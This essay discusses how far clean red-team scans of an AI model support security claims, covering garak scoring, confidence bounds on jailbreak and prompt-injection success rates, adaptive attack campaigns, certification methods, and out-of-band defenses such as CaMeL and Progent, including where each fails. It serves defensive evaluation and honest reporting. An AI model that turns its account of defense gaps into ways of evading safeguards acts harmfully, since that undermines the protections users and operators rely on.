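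A clean scan gets a Z-score of +2 if the bag's average pass rate is 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, but a Z-score of 0 if every model in the bag passes every prompt. The developers set a minimum standard deviation so that the formula still works in the second case. garak's aggregate score uses the worse of two grades, one for the pass rate and one for the Z-score, so a perfect result on a probe that every model passes doesn't automatically earn the top grade.

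The calibration is useful because a result that nearly every system achieves cannot change belief much. Suppose half of all comparable systems are weak and 95% of all the systems pass the scan. Even if every sound system passes, sound systems make up at most 50 ÷ 95, or 53%, of those that pass. A clean scan therefore cannot lower the probability of weakness from 50% to less than 47%. A probe that many models in the bag fail can at least detect some weaknesses.

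But the bag does not give the likelihood ratio, because nobody has sorted its models into weak and sound. A high Z-score shows that the target did better than other models on these prompts, which garak's developers warn can happen even when all of them did badly. The bag may also contain few systems that withstand adaptive attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An assistant could have a better pass rate on the fixed prompts than all three and still be vulnerable to the same attacker.

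## Which security claims a low rate supports

A clean scan can lower the probability that an assistant is weak, but not to zero. A single verified hit, such as the assistant forwarding a confidential email to a stranger, shows that at least one attack works, even if the assistant later refuses thousands of others. Hits have to be verified because detectors sometimes flag harmless responses.

Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be correct because nobody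 knew in advance which ones would come up.

A language model is harder to test than the multiplier. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The model's output is also partly random, and attackers, unlike the multiplier's users, look for inputs that make it fail.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out two exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. A tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are only finitely many, and tests rule out bugs for the inputs tested. If a model's output is random, however, testing a prompt can only bound how often it succeeds.

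### Claims of insecurity

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that if no observation can show that a system is secure, no observation can refute the claim that it is insecure. This is awkward for critics of testing. For example, years without a break-in don't refute the claim that an attacker will guess a six-character bank password, because the break-in may still come. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

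"An adaptive attacker will break this assistant" is also unfalsifiable, because if ten attackers fail, a critic can always reply that the eleventh would be better. Herley recommends stating the conditions under which the claim would be wrong. For example, "An attacker with 800 queries will succeed in at least half of these scenarios" could turn out to be false, whereas a critic can defend "A sufficiently motivated attacker will succeed" after any failed attack by calling the attacker insufficiently motivated.

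Herley also argues that lists of recommended defenses only grow, because a successful attack can show that a defense is not enough, but no observation can show that a defense is unnecessary. A team that adds a filter after every published jailbreak will have this problem unless it measures whether each filter reduces successful attacks.

### Whether testing is worthless

Böhme (2024) argues in *Guarantees in Security* that scanning is useful even though no number of misses proves security. He compares it to fishing with a net, which is useful even though some fish slip through. He also thinks we must assume that every sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. In a 2024 hacking contest, one person demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, which expert teams had been defending for years.

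Böhme recommends that whenever a flaw gets through, developers fix both the system and the tools that missed it, after finding out why they missed it. If an attack later succeeds against the team's assistant, the team should add it to the corpus and check whether the detector would have recognised it. The next clean scan will then rule out a little more than the last one.

The objection also assumes that only a proof is worth having. Kaur compares safety benchmarks to early drug trials, when people took the absence of side effects in a few patients as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators demanded trials large enough to support the claims made from them, rather than dismissing trials as uninformative. The same standard seems right for scans. The team's 520 prompts are enough to detect whether an update has made the assistant vulnerable to many old attacks,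 so they are worth running before every release.

### From narrow claims to broad ones

The table lists six claims that people might make after a clean scan.

| Claim | Does the clean scan support it? | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector marked no hits on these prompts, in this configuration, on this date | Yes | The run log, and a check that every prompt got a response |
| Repeated runs of the same prompts have an average success rate below a stated bound | Yes, if the responses are independent and the configuration stays the same | The detector's miss rate |
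| Prompts from the same source have an average success rate below a stated bound | Only if the prompts are a random sample from that source | A definition of the source, random sampling, and an allowance for shared templates |
| The assistant resists rewordings of these prompts | No | Results on rewordings written by a stated method, without selecting them by outcome |
| The assistant resists an attacker with a stated budget | No | Several independent adaptive campaigns with that budget, and a positive control |
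| No successful attack exists | No | No test is enough; a proof can support a narrower claim under stated assumptions |

Even the narrowest claims depend on the configuration. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the sampled responses to one prompt included no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

The bound on repeated runs applies to the average over all 520 prompts. A team might want to make the stronger claim that each prompt succeeds on fewer than 1% of tries. To be 95% confident in all 520 claims at once, it would have to divide the 5% risk of error by 520 and solve 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 ÷ 520, where n is the number of clean responses needed for each prompt. That takes 921 responses per prompt, or 478,920 in total.

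*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also describes a way to show that a prompt with no successes in testing can still succeed. Its algorithm steers the model towards harmful responses, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives the ones it finds. If the detector has labelled those responses correctly, the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the prompt's success rate. The method can therefore refute a claim that the rate is zero but can't confirm it.

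Kaur orders a similar list of claims by the strength of the statistical evidence instead of by breadth. If a kind of harm has an expected rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs supports the claim that the odds of weakness have fallen by a factor of ten. If the expected rate is one in 10,000, the same run supports only an upper bound of one in 174 on the rate. Kaur thinks developers should publish that bound in the second case instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

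### Certification over a defined distribution

A claim about prompts "from the same source" is hard to support because most corpora have no clearly defined source. In statistical certification, the tester solves this by first defining the source as a procedure that generates prompts, then sampling from it at random.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such procedures. One program links harmful questions of similar meaning into a network, then follows a random path through it, never repeating a question, to produce a conversation of several turns. The tester collects independent conversations, counts the failures, and computes an exact confidence interval, as a team would for a scan. Because the program chose the conversations at random, the interval applies to the average failure rate over all the conversations it could have generated. Using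 another program, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

For each sampled prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that the model breaks a rule, so the result doesn't depend on which response the model happened to give. The conclusion about the whole distribution is still statistical. In a privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. The contexts came from a prepared bank of jailbreak personas and instructions, so this bound doesn't apply to personas that an attacker invents.

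Statistical certification gives a guarantee about an average over a distribution of prompts that the tester chose, and an attacker has no reason to draw prompts from that distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues call it the strongest guarantee available for deployed systems, since some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. They may be right if the tester treats the model as a black box.

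A certificate also no longer holds when the system changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) explains that the distribution may well contain jailbreaks, but a new model, new decoding settings or a new mix of prompts requires a new calculation. For a fixed judge, the recalculation takes one pass over a newly labelled sample.

Choosing the best of several configurations also affects the bound. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) generate several sets of instructions for a language model that acts as a filter. They test each set on held-out attacks, keep the sets whose upper bound on missed attacks is low enough, and choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. To allow for this choice, they divide the permitted risk of error by the number of candidate sets.

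If a team tries 20 system prompts on the same 520 attacks and reports only the one with no successful attacks, it should make the same correction, which raises its upper bound from 0.57% to 1.15%. If the team rewrote each system prompt after seeing which attacks had worked, even this correction may be too small, and the simplest solution is to test the final version on fresh attacks. Jawad and colleagues' guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, and an attacker who studies the filter would make that assumption false.

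Another kind of certificate covers attacks that tend to fail when some of their characters are changed. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually, and proposed a certificate that assumes only that attacks fail with at least a stated probability after that many changes. Neither version covers an attack that survives such changes, as a persuasive request in ordinary language might. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that the system is then as vulnerable as the undefended model.

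### Adaptive campaigns and human testers

If the team commissions ten adaptive campaigns of up to 800 queries each and all ten fail, it can say with 95% confidence that such campaigns succeed less than 26% of the time. The campaigns must be independent, which Kaur takes to mean that each uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the others.

The stated budget should cover the attacker's time, money, skill and access to the system as well as the number of queries.

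Nasr and colleagues would probably find a claim of security up to a stated budget too modest. They argue that a defense that fails after a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in the cryptographic sense, which requires that breaking it take more computation than anyone can perform. They are right that the team shouldn't call such an assistant "secure". But it matters to the team whether an attack costs $10 or $10,000, and an attacker can disprove a claim that states a budget.

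People should also do some of the testing. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of the defenses, and researchers to spend some time trying to break their own work by hand. If a public contest ends without a successful attack, the organisers can say that a crowd of that size, with those prizes and that much time, did not find one. A better-paid attacker, or one who learns of a technique invented after the contest, still might.

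Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating an automated attack as a target, since training against an attack makes it a weaker test.

### Restrictions built into the design

Dijkstra reasoned from the multiplier's structure instead of treating it as a black box, and the team can sometimes do the same. If the team's assistant can read and summarise emails but has no tool for sending them, the team knows without testing any prompts that no text in an email can make it forward a message. This holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't rule out other harms, such as a misleading summary.

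Many agents need tools that can do damage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares defenses, including CaMeL and Progent, that check an agent's actions outside the model. A separate program blocks any action its rules don't permit, however strongly an injection has influenced the model.

They compare this with the solution to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Developers solved that problem by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The database then treated the inserted text only as data. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so these defenses separate the two outside the model.

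Such defenses control actions, so they don't stop a jailbroken chatbot from writing something harmful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most are better at blocking unauthorised actions than at stopping data from leaking through indirect channels. The defenses also depend on knowing which text to trust. If an attacker tricks a user into pasting malicious text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own words. In Progent, a language model writes the rules, and they may permit something they shouldn't.

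Narisetty and colleagues also point out that developers had mostly tested these defenses on fixed attacks. When Narisetty's team tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one adaptive template on a weak model and make no strong claim. But Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Progent and CaMeL also did no better than fixed ones, so the evidence for this kind of defense is getting stronger.

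The loss of usefulness varies a lot. CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defense. Ma and colleagues found a much larger loss with the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

A formal proof can support a stronger claim than any of these tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", that computations pass on to their results. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted results. One version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, so it covers every possible injection text. It does not cover what someone might learn from whether a program finishes running, and it does not protect against a developer labeling an untrusted source as trusted.

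Böhme uses seL4 to show how such a guarantee can fail. seL4 is the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and a 200,000-line proof that it keeps information confidential. Four years after the proof, researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes. The proof did not cover timing. As Herley notes, every proof of security begins with assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do, and a successful attack may be the first sign that one of them was wrong. A proof can therefore show, at most, that no attack of a certain kind exists if its assumptions hold.

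### Two versions of the same result

A press release might describe the invented scan like this:

> The assistant faced 520 real-world attacks and blocked every one. It is 100% resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Suppose the detector had recognised 70% of successful attacks in an earlier test, and the 520 prompts were variants of 26 templates. A correct version, with invented dates and version numbers, would be:

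On 14 September 2026, the team sent 520 stored jailbreak and prompt injection texts (corpus version 3.2) to version 1.8 of the assistant, with its normal system prompt, filters and settings, and received one response to each. The detector found no successful attacks. Allowing for the 30% of successes that the detector missed in an earlier test, the average success rate of these prompts is below 0.82% per response (one-sided 95% upper bound). This bound applies only to these prompts, because they are variants of 26 templates and not a random sample of attacks in circulation. The team did not test rewordings, repeated attempts, conversations of several turns, languages other than English, or attackers who adapt to the assistant's responses.

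The revised claim omits "blocked every one" because the team knows only that the detector marked no hits. The detector may have missed a success, and an attack can also fail because the assistant misunderstood it. The revised claim also omits "real-world attacks" because the team replayed texts written for other systems, and the phrase suggests that people had tried to break this assistant.

The correct version replaces "100%" with the counts and an upper bound. The bound is 0.82% instead of 0.57% to account for the detector's misses, and it would be higher if the 70% came from a small test. The words "per response" matter because an attacker can try the same prompt again.

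"Resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection" is the most serious overstatement, because it covers every attack of either kind when the team tested only 520 texts. The correct version specifies the texts, the assistant and the date, and lists what the team left out. Without that list, readers may assume the team tested everything relevant.

The correct version is too long for a slide. A shorter one could read, "None of the 520 stored attacks succeeded, with one response tested per attack. The average success rate on these prompts is below 0.82%. Adaptive attacks were not tested." If only one sentence fits, the last should stay, because readers are unlikely to guess it.

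### What a report must state

Anyone who publishes a low attack success rate should give readers enough information to check the bound and see where it stops applying:

- the name and version of the corpus, and the date of the run
- the system's configuration, including the model version, system prompt, filters, tools and temperature
- what counts as one trial: a response, a prompt, an attack goal or a whole campaign
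- the numbers of hits and trials, how many requests failed or came back empty, and how many configurations the team tried on the same corpus
- the shares of real successes that the detector misses and of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, and how the team measured them
- the upper bound, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and which prompts it applies to
- how many templates the prompts share, and what correlation the team assumed between them
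- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether later attempts could use earlier responses
- which attack types the team did not test

Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 entries, to be completed separately for each model and kind of harm. It includes two bounds if prompts share templates: the exact bound, calculated from the actual numbers of hits and trials, and a bound from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur advises against putting the effective number of trials into the exact formula, because the formula requires a whole number and the effective number usually isn't one.

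The template asks for the success rate on a positive control and the results on attack families held out from development. Many teams have measured neither, so Kaur's claim that laboratories already have everything the template asks for seems optimistic. Most of the shorter list is easy to fill in, because the log that garak saves for each run contains the model's parameters, every prompt and response, and the scores. The team must measure the detector's errors separately and work out for itself which attacks are missing.

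Kaur also wants developers to publish their target rates and decision rules before the test. Otherwise a team that finds three successful attacks can decide afterwards that three is acceptable, or drop the prompts that caused them and report no successful attacks on the other 517.
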